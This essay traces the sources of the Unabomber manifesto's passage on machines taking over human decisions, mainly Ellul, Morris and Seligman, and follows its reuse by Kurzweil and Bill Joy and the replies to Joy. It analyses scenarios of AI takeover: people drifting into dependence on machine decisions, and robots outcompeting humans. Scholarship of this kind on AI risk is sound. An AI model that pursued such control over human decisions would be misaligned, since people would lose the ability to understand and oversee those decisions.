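Kaczynski comes closest to Ellul in arguing that the technological system is indivisible. In paragraph 121 FC argues that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because progress in medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, computing and other fields. Ellul had made the general point forty years earlier. Someone else could have reached it independently, as Winner's car example suggests. But a reference in Kaczynski's own hand shows when he knew Ellul's book, and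 the likeness covers several linked claims, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

The main thing Kaczynski dropped from Ellul was the term "technique", which covered the habit of looking for the most efficient way to do things. Ellul would have counted a school timetable as part of the problem even in a country without electricity. Kaczynski also complained about schools and management, but he thought that a society of small groups could live freely once it had lost large-scale industry, and he considered the methods of village craftsmen harmless. His narrower target made a revolution conceivable, because a movement can at least imagine destroying an industrial system, while the habit Ellul described would survive in the revolutionaries themselves.

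### Morris, Seligman and the power process

Kaczynski took from Ellul an account of how people lose control of technology. Ellul did not explain why people's bodies and minds need control, so Kaczynski turned to popular science for an explanation.

In *The Human Zoo* (1969), Desmond Morris compared people in cities to zoo animals, which get food and shelter without effort and have to fill their remaining time in surroundings that do not suit them. He thought that both carry on a "stimulus struggle", inventing problems for the satisfaction of solving them. He called some of the results "survival-substitute activities", which resemble Kaczynski's "surrogate activities" in both concept and wording.

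In Martin Seligman's best-known experiments, dogs that had received electric shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. He called this learned helplessness and proposed, in *Helplessness* (1975), that it resembled human depression. He also suggested that rewards that arrive whatever a person does might have a similar effect. Kaczynski took notes on the book. The manifesto's example of a man who can have anything by wishing for it, and who ends up depressed, would fit well in it.

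According to Fleming, the power process combines Morris's stimulus struggle with Seligman's helplessness. The idea that people need goals that take effort comes from Morris, and the idea that their efforts have to make a difference comes from Seligman. Kaczynski cannot have taken the second idea from *Helplessness* when he wrote the 1971 essay, because the book did not exist yet. The title of "Reflections on Purposeful Work", an essay he worked on between 1978 and 1983, suggests that he was combining the two ideas in those years.

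Fleming traces a third concept, oversocialization, to the French biologist René Dubos, though he is less sure of this link. Kaczynski called people oversocialized if they had absorbed society's rules so thoroughly that any forbidden thought made them ashamed.

These borrowings make the manifesto sound more scientific than its sources justify. Seligman's dogs had no influence over the shocks, whereas a clerk in an industrial city has no influence over the national economy but a good deal over her work, her friends and her garden. The experiments don't show that her lack of influence over the economy cancels out the influence she does have. Kaczynski himself extended the laboratory findings to industrial society as a whole. He supported this mainly by pointing to how common depression and anxiety are, without showing that they were rarer before factories.

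Fleming does not admire Kaczynski for this synthesis. He told The Irish Times (*'His concerns seem prescient in retrospect'*, 2023) that he would not treat Kaczynski as a philosopher whose ideas can be considered apart from the killings. In his 2024 article, he argues that psychology may help to explain why Kaczynski turned to violence, but that his choice of scientists and executives as victims makes sense only in light of his ideology.

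### Whether the intelligent machines have a source

No source is known for paragraphs 172 to 174, which discuss machines taking over human decisions. Much of the theory around them comes from Ellul, Morris and Seligman, but Morris wrote about cities and Seligman about helplessness, and Fleming's 2024 article names no source for the idea about machines. In 1995, the year he finished the manifesto, Kaczynski drafted advice to Earth First!, which he never sent, recommending that its journal devote at least half its pages to subjects such as genetic engineering, computer technology and propaganda. He was therefore thinking about computers as a political subject that year, but the draft does not explain where he got the idea that they might take over human decisions.

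The closest passage in Ellul discusses politicians and their expert advisers, in *The Technological Society*. The experts study a problem and present the solution. The politician can refuse it in principle, but in practice only one solution looks reasonable and he chooses another at his own risk, so the decision follows from the experts' work. Ellul then repeats, with explicit reservations, the journalist Robert Jungk's claim that a government computer in Washington had decided to recall General Douglas MacArthur from the Korean War after solving equations about his strategy.

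The drift argument has the same structure. Better results lead people to accept decisions they did not make, and eventually refusing becomes too dangerous. Kaczynski knew the book and could well have remembered the passage, but no published document shows that he had it in mind.

Kaczynski also changed Ellul's argument. Ellul thought politicians had lost their freedom to choose even though they still held office and signed the orders, and that it made little difference whether a person or a machine did the calculating. Kaczynski thought the machines' intelligence did make a difference. Ellul's politician can still understand a decision if he listens to his experts, and he can call in other experts with other figures. By the last stage Kaczynski describes, people can no longer understand the decisions, and nobody is left who could check them.

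If Ellul influenced paragraphs 172 to 174, he contributed their pattern of reasoning. The paragraphs contain neither his name nor his concept of technique. Joy's essay presents them on their own and never mentions Ellul, so its readers would have had no reason to look for his influence.

### Ellul's faith and the question of letters

Ellul's two main commitments, to Karl Marx and to Protestant Christianity, both began in the early 1930s. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, describes him as a nonconformist in each. His father was skeptical of religion, and his mother, a devout Protestant, kept her faith to herself, as her husband wished. Ellul earned a doctorate in the history of law in 1936, and Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, later honored him for helping to save French Jews.

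Kaczynski shared neither commitment. He spent much of the manifesto attacking the left, to which Ellul belonged, and his view of nature was thoroughly Darwinian. He did call himself an anarchist in his letters to the newspapers, and Ellul is the only recognizable anarchist who appears prominently in his papers. But Fleming found that when Kaczynski wrote the manifesto, he had read only Ellul's books on technology, propaganda and revolution, and none of those on anarchism. In June 1995 Kaczynski told The New York Times that he and his supposed group had needed a label and no other seemed to fit. In 2012 he called the choice a "big, big mistake".

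The books by Ellul that Kaczynski had not read reject violence. Ellul's anarchism was Christian and began from the refusal to kill or coerce. He regarded violence as part of the world of necessity, so he thought anyone who used it to win freedom had already submitted to what they were fighting.

Ellul's *Autopsy of Revolution*, published in English in 1971, is closer to Kaczynski than this suggests. Ellul argued that the only revolution worth having would be one against the technological society, and he warned that it would mean less efficiency, a lower standard of living and fewer large public programs. He thought people who would not accept these losses were not ready for it. Kaczynski, who already lived with such losses in a cabin without electricity, might easily have taken this as an invitation. But Ellul expected such a revolution to begin with individuals who learned to contemplate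 instead of constantly acting, and he doubted that it would come. The Society Pages published a complaint in 2012 that Kaczynski had egregiously misused Ellul's ideas. The complaint is fair about Kaczynski's remedy, but he reproduced most of Ellul's diagnosis accurately, as far as the comparison shows.

Ellul's theory also suggests an objection to Kaczynski's whole career. In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski advises his followers to study earlier movements and "the techniques developed by successful leaders." A movement that selects its methods by what has worked is practicing technique in Ellul's sense, even if it aims to destroy industry.

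It is uncertain whether Kaczynski and Ellul ever wrote to each other. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) quotes the writer Hayward, who says that Kaczynski "had even corresponded with Jacques Ellul" and that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. Hayward was discussing Chase's biography along with the manifesto, and may have found the claim in the biography. The papers that Encyc lists from Fleming's study include letters to Zerzan and other writers, but none to or from Ellul. This is only weak evidence against a correspondence, because most of the Labadie letters date from after Kaczynski's arrest in April 1996, and Ellul had died in May 1994. Any surviving letters between them would have to be among the cabin papers or Ellul's own. They would add little evidence that Kaczynski knew Ellul's theory, which his 1971 essay already proves,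 but only they could show whether Ellul learned what Kaczynski intended or tried to talk him out of it.

### Competition among systems

Kaczynski moved further from Ellul in prison. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) he rebuilt the argument around what he called self-propagating systems, which tend to promote their own survival and growth. Animals, companies, governments and political movements are all examples. Jacobi, who reviewed the book for a site that campaigns for wild nature, quotes its first proposition, that natural selection will produce systems with ever subtler and more sophisticated ways of surviving and spreading. Jacobi notes that this agrees with theories of cultural evolution, which treat customs and institutions as subject to selection, but leaves open whether Kaczynski had learned from them.

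Kaczynski's own example is a forest shared by several small rival kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food, feed more people and raise a larger army. One that saves its trees for the future will fall to its neighbors before it can benefit from them. The kingdoms may all understand that clearing the forest will ruin the region, but they clear it anyway.

The drift argument and Ellul's theory both assume that people prefer the better result. The argument about the kingdoms needs no such preference, because kingdoms that act otherwise disappear. Kaczynski applied the same reasoning to advanced machines. Once machines can do all useful work better than people, an organization that keeps feeding and housing people bears a cost that its rivals can avoid. This rules out the good shepherds that paragraph 174 of the manifesto had allowed for, because they would lose ground to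 less soft-hearted competitors.

The argument works only if losers vanish and others take their place. Selection among bacteria acts on millions of competitors, with a new generation every hour or so. The world has about two hundred states, few of which have disappeared by conquest since 1945, and Kaczynski expected the systems that matter to become fewer and larger. With so few competitors, chance and the decisions of particular leaders have more influence on the outcome. The kingdoms in the example could also sign a treaty to protect the trees. Kaczynski thought such agreements would break down as soon as one party saw an advantage in cheating. Many have, but states have kept others for decades.

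## How the passage reached Bill Joy and what he made of it

Joy found paragraphs 172 to 174 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by Kurzweil, who looked forward to intelligent machines. The passage comes near the end of a chapter on the computers of that time, which Kurzweil opens by imagining that all of them stop. In 1960, this would only have made a few thousand scientists wait longer for their printouts. In 1999, the electricity would fail first, and most trucks, trains, telephones and banks would fail too. Many people took comfort in being able to switch the machines off, but Kurzweil thought the machines were closer to being able to switch people off. His readers had therefore already encountered the subject of dependence on computers when they reached Kaczynski's passage.

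### Kurzweil's use of the passage

Kurzweil put the passage under his own heading, "The New Luddite Challenge", without an introduction. Kaczynski's name appears only at the end, and readers had to turn a page to find it. Kurzweil then describes the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked factory machines in 1812, before discussing employment. He notes that between 1870 and 1998 the number of Americans with jobs rose from 12 million to 126 million, or from about a third of the civilian population to about two thirds. In his view, automation removes low-skill jobs and creates high-skill ones, so people need more education.

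Kurzweil admits that this cannot go on forever, because the ladder will eventually rise beyond the ability of any human, however well educated. He answers that people will have to merge with their technology. This would address Kaczynski's worry only for those who merged. Anyone who refused would still live among machines with better judgment than their own, and Kurzweil expects people without such upgrades to seem dumb within several decades.

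Kurzweil thought Kaczynski had made a compelling case about the damage done by industrialization, but he rejected the proposed return to nature, writing that there was too little nature left and too many people.

Many of the chapters end with a conversation between Kurzweil and Molly, an invented reader who asks him awkward questions. She wonders whether people already depend on machines as completely as Kaczynski feared. Kurzweil replies that they do, but that machines are not yet intelligent enough for the rest of the scenario to happen. Fulano had made the same point about dependence in 1996 and used it against Kaczynski.

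Molly also complains that Kurzweil is discrediting the Luddites by making a murderer their spokesman. Kurzweil calls the objection legitimate and suggests he could defend the quotation as an example of violent opposition to technology, which he thinks may well return in the coming century. When Molly points out that he seemed to be using it as more than an example, he admits he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with.

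Kurzweil then quotes paragraph 121, which argues that people cannot keep only the good parts of technology. This is the point on which Kaczynski stays closest to Ellul. Kurzweil accepts it and disagrees only with the judgment that the bad parts outweigh the good. He believes the gains are worth the risk, but concedes that he cannot easily demonstrate this belief. Readers of his popular book about intelligent machines therefore encountered Ellul's idea with the author's endorsement, but could not learn from the discussion that it was Ellul's.

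Molly thinks terrorism undermines the positions it publicizes, because people come to see the terrorist's ideas as crazy. Kurzweil replies that people partly conclude that an evil act must come from an evil theory, but also suspect that someone who felt so strongly may have had a point, and that a milder version of the view might be legitimate. He offers no evidence for either reaction, though psychologists can test for both. His own conduct fits the second, since he condemned the bombings and was glad that Kaczynski was in prison, but still printed about 600 words of Kaczynski's argument.

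### The copy Joy worked from

Joy met Kurzweil by chance in the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar at the Telecosm conference, where both were speakers. Joy was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness. Searle and Kurzweil resumed an argument that Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such robots science fiction, and he was disturbed to hear Kurzweil, whom he respected, call them a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of the book.

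In *The 21st Century* (2001), the text of a talk from November 2000, Kurzweil also remembers the bar and places it at Lake Tahoe. In a panel discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said he had concentrated on danger in the book because critics complained that his first book neglected it, and that Joy "picked up on the downside scenarios". Kurzweil recalled that Joy's article came out about eight months later, but the gap was about eighteen months, since Joy dates the meeting to autumn 1998 and *Wired* published the essay in April 2000.

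Joy does not say whether the preprint already included the Kaczynski passage or whether he first read it in the finished book, but his wording shows that he copied it from Kurzweil. In the text of The Washington Post (1995), Kaczynski denies that people would be foolish enough to "hand over all power", and he ends paragraph 173 with people unable to "turn the machine off". Kurzweil's version has "all the power" and "the machines", and it has "more" instead of "more and more". All three changes appear in Joy's essay. Joy also reproduces Kurzweil's heading above the quotation as though it belonged to the passage, but the manifesto's heading for this part is "The Future".

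Joy then made two slips of his own, dropping a "to" from the sentence about harmless hobbies and changing "most certainly will not be free" to "will most certainly not be free". Kurzweil's version matches the Post's in both places. The changes accumulate as one would expect if Kurzweil copied the Post's text and Joy copied Kurzweil's, although Kurzweil may have used another copy of the manifesto. Nothing in Joy's essay suggests that he had read the rest of the manifesto.

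### Joy's friends and his admission

Joy began handing friends Kurzweil's book, letting them read the quotation, and watching their reaction as they discovered who had written it. He must have expected the name to make a difference, but he does not record how many friends he tried this on or whether any of them changed their minds. Every friend apparently read the passage before learning who wrote it, so he had nobody to compare them with, and all of them knew that Joy thought the passage worth reading. The episode shows that he considered the author's identity a problem, but not how large a problem it was for anybody else.

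"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" presents the passage to readers as Joy first encountered it, quoting it before naming Kaczynski as its author. Joy then writes that he is "no apologist for Kaczynski" and recalls the people killed and wounded, including his friend David Gelernter, whom he calls one of the most brilliant computer scientists of the time. Joy had felt that he could easily be the next target. He describes Kaczynski's actions as murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. Yet he admits, with stated difficulty, that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt compelled to confront it.

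In a note, Joy also quotes Gelernter on the newspapers' decision to print the manifesto. Gelernter thought it was a hard decision, since printing it meant giving in to terrorism but might stop the killing. He would have advised the newspapers against it, and he supposed he was glad they had not asked him.

Joy's care with these sentences is direct evidence of stigma, because he evidently thought he could not quote the passage without condemning Kaczynski and limiting how far he agreed with him. The stigma did not stop him from quoting it, though he could have relied on other writers who expected machines to displace people, or paraphrased the argument without naming its author.

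The word "Luddite" also troubled Joy. After several paragraphs about his childhood and career, he remarks that he is clearly not a Luddite. Later he defends the environmentalists Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had warned about genetically engineered crops, against the same label.

### Kaczynski's argument under another name

Immediately after the admission, Joy interprets Kaczynski's vision as a case of unintended consequences and compares it to Murphy's law, the saying that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. His examples are bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that became resistant to the insecticide DDT. He thinks such surprises happen because complex systems have many interacting parts, so any change spreads in ways that are hard to predict.

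Joy's reading of the scenario as an unintended consequence is accurate about the outcome, since the people in it do not intend to lose control, but it misses how they lose it. When bacteria become resistant, a treatment stops working, whereas in the drift argument the machines keep working and people hand over more decisions because the results are better. Joy also thinks complexity makes consequences hard to foresee, while Kaczynski thinks it makes the decisions themselves too hard for people.

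The difference affects which remedy would work. Someone who fears unexpected results will want more caution and better design, but neither would help much in Kaczynski's scenario, where people would have to refuse something that was doing what they wanted.

Joy found further support in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, who had founded a large robotics research program at Carnegie Mellon University. When land connected North and South America, Moravec writes, slightly more efficient northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expects robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Companies run by robots would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up their prices until humans could not afford to live.

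Suppose, for example, that a family can grow five tonnes of grain a year on a field, while a robot company can use the same field to make goods worth 25 tonnes of grain. The company can offer the landlord ten tonnes in rent, and the family cannot offer more than five, so the family loses the field even though nobody wishes it harm. Moravec thinks governments could delay this result through taxes. A tax of one fifth on the company's output would bring in five tonnes, enough to replace everything the family used to grow.

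Joy calls Moravec "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument", but the two men describe different processes. Moravec's robots outbid people, even if people never ask them to decide anything. The two arguments connect through the tax, which protects the family only as long as some government can impose it on the robot companies. If officials had come to rely on machines to run the economy and set the taxes, Kaczynski's argument about drifting into dependence would apply to them. Joy does not make this connection. He reports Moravec's advice that people's main task in the 21st century would be to keep the robot industries cooperative by passing laws that require them to be "nice", and Moravec's belief that robots would succeed human beings anyway.

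Joy next flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer who had co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation, and Hillis's wife, Pati. Joy went through the ideas and passages that worried him. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was not wholly surprised, since he had seen a quote in Kurzweil's book in which Hillis said he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

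Hillis offered gradual change as reassurance, although Kaczynski had warned against it. Kaczynski argued in the manifesto that small steps allow people to lose their freedom without resisting. The two men could agree on every fact about the process and still disagree about whether people who had got used to the result would have reason to complain. Kaczynski thought they would, because he believed that people could be content and unfree. Joy does not discuss this disagreement. Hillis was answering Kurzweil's scenario, in which humans merge with robots, and Joy records no reply from him to the idea that people would let machines decide for them.

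### Self-replication and knowledge

After the dinner, Joy turns to a danger that Kaczynski had not mentioned in the passage. Robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (molecule-scale machines) could all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, something that copies itself can quickly get out of control. A single machine or organism that doubled every day would become more than a billion after thirty days. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable machines, and he feared the same process in the physical world.

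Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated as GNR, would allow individuals and small groups to cause accidents and abuses with knowledge alone. He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Building nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to need large-scale activity. Governments had developed these older weapons, largely in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the GNR technologies for profit and under competitive pressure.

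In genetics, Joy feared that somebody would create a plague, by accident or on purpose. In nanotechnology, he feared selectively destructive devices and "gray goo", the nickname for self-copying machines that spread until they ruin the biosphere. In robotics, he feared that a robot species would replace humanity, and he doubted that people who downloaded their minds into machines would still be human.

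Joy first presented Kaczynski as the source of an argument about machines, but within a couple of pages he was also using him as an example of a dangerous individual. Kaczynski was a man working alone with a grievance, the kind of person he expected the new technologies to empower. Joy recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist takes revenge with a disease, and remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician.

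Joy based his timetable on computing power. He thought that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which meant that power would double about every 18 months. He considered this enough power for an intelligent robot, and a robot species only a small step further. But he also wrote that his career had taught him how hard it is to make software reliable, and that designers tend to overestimate their abilities. He used this as a reason to expect trouble from intelligent machines. It is just as good a reason to doubt that anyone would know how to build them by 2030.

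Joy found his historical lesson in the atomic bomb. Fear that Hitler might get one first had driven the project, yet the work continued after Germany's defeat. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued that the United Nations should know about atomic weapons before it was founded. Joy thought the more likely reason was momentum, since the first test was almost ready. The physicists had gone ahead even though they had once calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Joy quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought the United States dropped the bomb on a city because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

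This is as close as Joy comes to describing autonomous technology at work, because the project would continue unless someone decided to stop it.

### Shields and relinquishment

Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither estimate is based on a record of similar cases, so both are informed guesses. But Joy needed only the weaker claim that extinction was a real possibility, which even Kurzweil, an optimist, had granted.

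He then rejects two ways of living with the technologies, moving into space and building shields. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the migrants might take their problems with them. On shields, Joy recalls the missile defense that the Reagan administration proposed. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had called a shield over the whole country nonsense. Joy also considers an idea from Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* had introduced him to nanotechnology in the 1980s. Drexler proposed an artificial immune system for the biosphere that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy answers that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself, as a real immune system can attack the body.

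Joy's case against shields is the least supported part of the essay. It offers one analogy from missiles and one from medicine, then asserts that similar difficulties apply to robotics and genetics. People are better off with immune systems than without them, even though immune systems sometimes attack the body.

Joy concludes that the only realistic alternative is relinquishment, or limiting the development of technologies too dangerous to pursue "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He recognizes that this asks a lot of a society that values open inquiry, but argues that people must reexamine even that value if unlimited knowledge endangers everyone.

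Joy's best precedent is the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without conditions. The Americans had realized that such weapons would take great effort to create but be easy to copy, so each advance would eventually arm other countries and terrorists. The 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons followed the same idea. Joy hoped abolishing nuclear weapons would strengthen the habit of giving up dangerous technologies, and thought cutting the world's stock to 100 would be enough to remove the threat of extinction. He admitted the politics would be hard, since the Senate had just rejected a nuclear test ban treaty.

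Joy also wanted a way to check that companies and governments had stopped. He proposed inspecting laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, with new protection for trade secrets. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules, even at great personal sacrifice. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

Joy also weakens his own precedents when he writes that verification is as difficult as telling forbidden work apart from legitimate work. By that rule, his successes come from easier cases. In 1945 governments could separate military from civilian nuclear technology reasonably well, and they could detect tests and measure radioactivity. Biological weapons have no commercial use. But Joy writes that the GNR technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", so a laboratory doing forbidden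 genetics might look much like one developing a cure.

Relinquishment faces a deeper difficulty because it assumes that people can give up a dangerous branch of technology and keep the rest. According to paragraph 121 of the manifesto, which Kurzweil had accepted, they cannot. Joy had Kurzweil's book, where this paragraph comes only a few pages after the one he quoted, but he does not mention or answer it. By the end of 2000, Kurzweil was making a related objection to Joy's proposal.

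Relinquishment would also do little about the danger in the passage that had set Joy thinking. The claims machine in the benefits office, for example, does not copy itself and is useless as a weapon, so inspectors looking for knowledge-enabled mass destruction would have no reason to object to it. A ban on all intelligent machines would stop the drift, but Joy never says which parts of robotics he would give up.

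### How the space is divided

A rough count of the essay, which runs to about 11,000 words without its notes, shows how the emphasis shifted.

| Subject | Approximate words |
|---|---|
| Quotation from Kaczynski | 600 |
| The part of that quotation about drifting into dependence | 245 |
| Naming Kaczynski, condemning him and admitting "some merit" | 130 |
| Explaining his vision as unintended consequences | 140 |
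| Quotation from Moravec on competition | 190 |
| Hillis and the dinner | 250 |
| Genetic engineering and nanotechnology, benefits included | 1,300 |
| History of the atomic bomb | 950 |
| Shields | 290 |
| Precedents for relinquishment, and verification | 640 |
| Joy's own discussion of people letting machines decide | 0 |

Joy gave the drift argument its largest magazine audience up to then but never commented on how it works. That omission is harder to explain than the passage's length, since a short passage can set the direction of a long essay. He worried about robots that would replace people and about people who would misuse knowledge. Readers who wanted to know whether a society might lose control through useful, obedient machines had only Kaczynski's paragraph to go on.

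Parts of the idea appear elsewhere in the essay. Joy writes that in each of the new fields "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" leads to great power and great danger, which resembles the drift argument but without machines making the decisions. He twice remarks that technical progress can take on a life of its own. He quotes Thoreau's complaint that people do not ride on the railroad but the railroad rides on them, and thinks humanity is heading into the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Near the end he borrows a Greek definition of happiness as the exercise of vital powers in a life that gives them scope, and concludes that people need meaningful challenges. This resembles the power process, but Joy credits Edith Hamilton's book *The Greek Way*, so he did not need Kaczynski for it.

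The essay and its notes don't mention Ellul, Mumford or Winner. The Jacques whom Joy thanks is Jacques Attali, a French thinker who had written about utopias. People kept telling Joy that experts had already written about all of this, and he replied that this did not mean it had reached anyone. He may have read Ellul without mentioning him, but there is no sign of it in the essay. He could have taken the idea that technology has a life of its own from Thoreau and the atomic scientists, whom he quotes.

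### The endorsement in Kaczynski's book

Ten years later, Feral House published *Technological Slavery* (2010), an enlarged collection of Kaczynski's writings, with a note at the front. The note lists his convictions, including those for killing three people, and denies any wish to justify the crimes. It then claims that "technophiles" such as Kurzweil and Joy had expressed regard for his writing, and quotes Joy as proof.

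Feral House's quotation begins with Joy's feeling that he could easily have been the next target. In his next sentence, Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but Feral House cut this without marking the gap. It also left out the earlier sentences about the dead and about Gelernter. The quotation then skips to Joy's remark that calling Kaczynski a Luddite does not dismiss his argument, followed by an ellipsis where nothing is missing. Joy then admits to seeing some merit in the reasoning "in [Kaczynski's writing]".

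Readers can see from the square brackets that somebody replaced Joy's words, but not what the original words were. Joy had written "this single passage", which limited his agreement to three paragraphs out of 232. Without that limit, he seems to find merit in the whole manifesto, and perhaps in everything else in the book. Readers also no longer see him condemn the author, so his sentence about being a possible target now strengthens the praise by showing that he had reason to fear the author.

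Kaczynski may have had nothing to do with this. In an author's note dated December 2009, he wrote that he had no control over how the publisher promoted the book and expected to find some of the promotion offensive. He treats Joy more fairly in his own foreword. To show that his opinion was not eccentric, he cites Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner as people whom nobody could call radical but who feared the consequences of technological progress.

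Kaczynski also writes that Joy, Rees and Posner are concerned mainly with physical disaster and with machines supplanting people. For the harm that technology does to human dignity, he refers readers to Ellul and Mumford, and he credits Ellul in particular with showing that modern technology has escaped human control.

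## How readers answered Joy between 2000 and 2006

When *Wired* published Joy's essay in April 2000, its readers learned who wrote the passage, as Joy's friends had before them. The first readers wrote to the magazine within hours, and the editors printed a selection of letters in July. In the introduction to Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), they claimed that members of Congress and President Clinton's inner circle had joined the discussion. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to a mailing list whose members had mostly attacked the essay, puts the number of correspondents at 85. Its writer was disappointed that most of them praised Joy, and noticed that many shared his forebodings "(and the Unabomber's)". The editors had published the essay and chose which letters to print, so the praise is weak evidence of what readers in general thought.

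Only two of the first 40 letters mention Kaczynski, and neither faults Joy for quoting him. The historian George Dyson thought people were becoming parts of a machine too big, and perhaps too intelligent, for them to understand. He added that "many of the things the Kaczynskis are afraid of have already happened". Amy Larkin, a producer, quoted the objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand all power to machines, which Kaczynski had raised in order to answer it. She replied that they had already surrendered their air, land and water to the automobile. Kaczynski had also used the car as an example, so Larkin was agreeing with him, probably without knowing it.

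David Morton, a historian of engineering, complained that Joy quoted people who feared what an "elite" might do to everyone else, while belonging to that elite himself. Morton almost certainly meant the Kaczynski passage, but he did not name Kaczynski.

### Who mentioned Kaczynski

Seven longer texts from 2000 and 2001 can be compared more closely. They all discuss Joy's essay in some detail and are still free to read online. Limiting the comparison to free texts favors engineers and futurists with their own websites.

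John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, wrote two of the replies. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) appeared within weeks in the magazine *The Industry Standard*, and *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) expanded the argument for a book. The philosopher Max More wrote *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) for the Extropy Institute, which he had helped to found and which promotes overcoming human limits through technology. Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written a thesis on self-replicating automata, reprinted Joy's essay with his own comments inserted in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000). Kilty's *Bill Joy's Fears* (2000) set out Joy's premises one by one and mocked most of them. Kurzweil replied in October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). The same month,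 Dixon previewed a lecture by Joy for a Princeton newspaper in *Manifest Technology* (2000).

| Reply | Names Kaczynski | Uses him against Joy | Answers the drift argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Duguid, April 2000 | No | No | No |
| Extropy Institute, May 2000 | No | No | No |
| Toth-Fejel, May 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, disputes it |
| Wired, first 40 letters, July 2000 | Two of 40 | No | Two letters broadly agree with it |
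| Dixon, October 2000 | No | No | No |
| Kurzweil, October 2000 | Yes | Uses his argument, not his crimes | No |
| Kilty, late 2000 | Yes | Yes, as a joke | Yes, disputes it |
| Brown and Duguid, 2001 | In an endnote | No | No |

Four of the seven longer texts name Kaczynski, but only Toth-Fejel and Kilty use him against Joy. Only these two dispute the drift argument. The other critics write about self-replicating machines, bans and the benefits of medicine, largely because Joy had not discussed the drift argument himself.

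More had seen Joy linked to Kaczynski but did not make the link in his own reply. On March 14, 2000, before he had read Joy's essay, More (2000) quoted a message from a man named John in a mailing-list thread titled "Luddites are everywhere!". John wrote that Joy had expressed sympathy for Kaczynski's ideas "if not the methods", and called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff". More's reply, published in May, compared Joy to theocrats, Neville Chamberlain and the most blinkered hippies of the 1960s, but never to the Unabomber. Given those comparisons, politeness was evidently not the reason. He may have thought the comparison to the Unabomber unfair, or seen no reason to remind readers of Kaczynski's argument.

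People who replied in public, then, did not usually use the link to Kaczynski against Joy. The count leaves out anyone who stopped reading at Kaczynski's name, anyone who agreed with the passage but did not want to say so, and any private arguments. In the same thread, Clements (2000) passed on More's news that Joy and others were debating the essay on a private *Wired* email list, where Charles Platt had criticized the magazine for publishing it. Platt may have objected to Kaczynski or to something else.

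Omissions of Kaczynski are also hard to interpret. Dixon credits Kurzweil with inspiring Joy and mentions Frank Herbert's plague novel, but he doesn't mention Kaczynski, although he calls the essay "Joy's manifesto". He may have been sparing his readers, or he may have thought Joy's passage on Kaczynski unimportant to a lecture on science and safety. Brown and Duguid mention Kaczynski only to illustrate that people who cut themselves off from others can be dangerous.

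### The two replies to the drift argument

Toth-Fejel argued that Kaczynski, a trained mathematician, had become the Unabomber by following his premises to their conclusion, and he was scared that Joy accepted the same premises. This is a poor argument that relies on guilt by association. Kurzweil and Moravec also expected machines to surpass people, and neither hurt anybody. Joy drew a different conclusion from Kaczynski's passage, that governments should agree on bans and inspect laboratories.

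Toth-Fejel had better objections. One was that people who understood intelligence well enough to build it could also increase their own. That would keep people competent to judge the machines' decisions only if they improved as fast as the machines did. A company can copy a better program onto all its computers in an afternoon, but each person has to learn separately or undergo some treatment.

He also asked why dependence was certain when people could choose otherwise, as the Amish do. Amish communities accept some technologies and refuse others, which counts against Kaczynski's claim that people cannot take the good parts of technology and leave the rest. But they live inside an industrial country that uses other technology to defend its borders and run hospitals, so their example shows only that a small group can refuse some technologies, not whether a whole society could.

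Toth-Fejel reacted most strongly to the idea of "useless" masses. It reminded him of the Nazi phrase "useless mouths," and he insisted that human worth does not depend on work. But Kaczynski was describing how a ruthless elite might think, and Toth-Fejel's disagreement would not stop such an elite.

Kilty thought it was too late to worry about dependence on technology. He argued that the Earth could not feed its population without it, and that he could not even publish his complaint without Microsoft's software. He also said that people had depended on animals and crops for thousands of years and nobody minded. David Watson had said in 1996 that the dependence already existed, but he meant it as an accusation, while Kilty found it reassuring. But farmers who depended on oxen still decided which fields to plow, and Kilty's summary of the drift argument leaves out the concern that machines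 would take over people's decisions.

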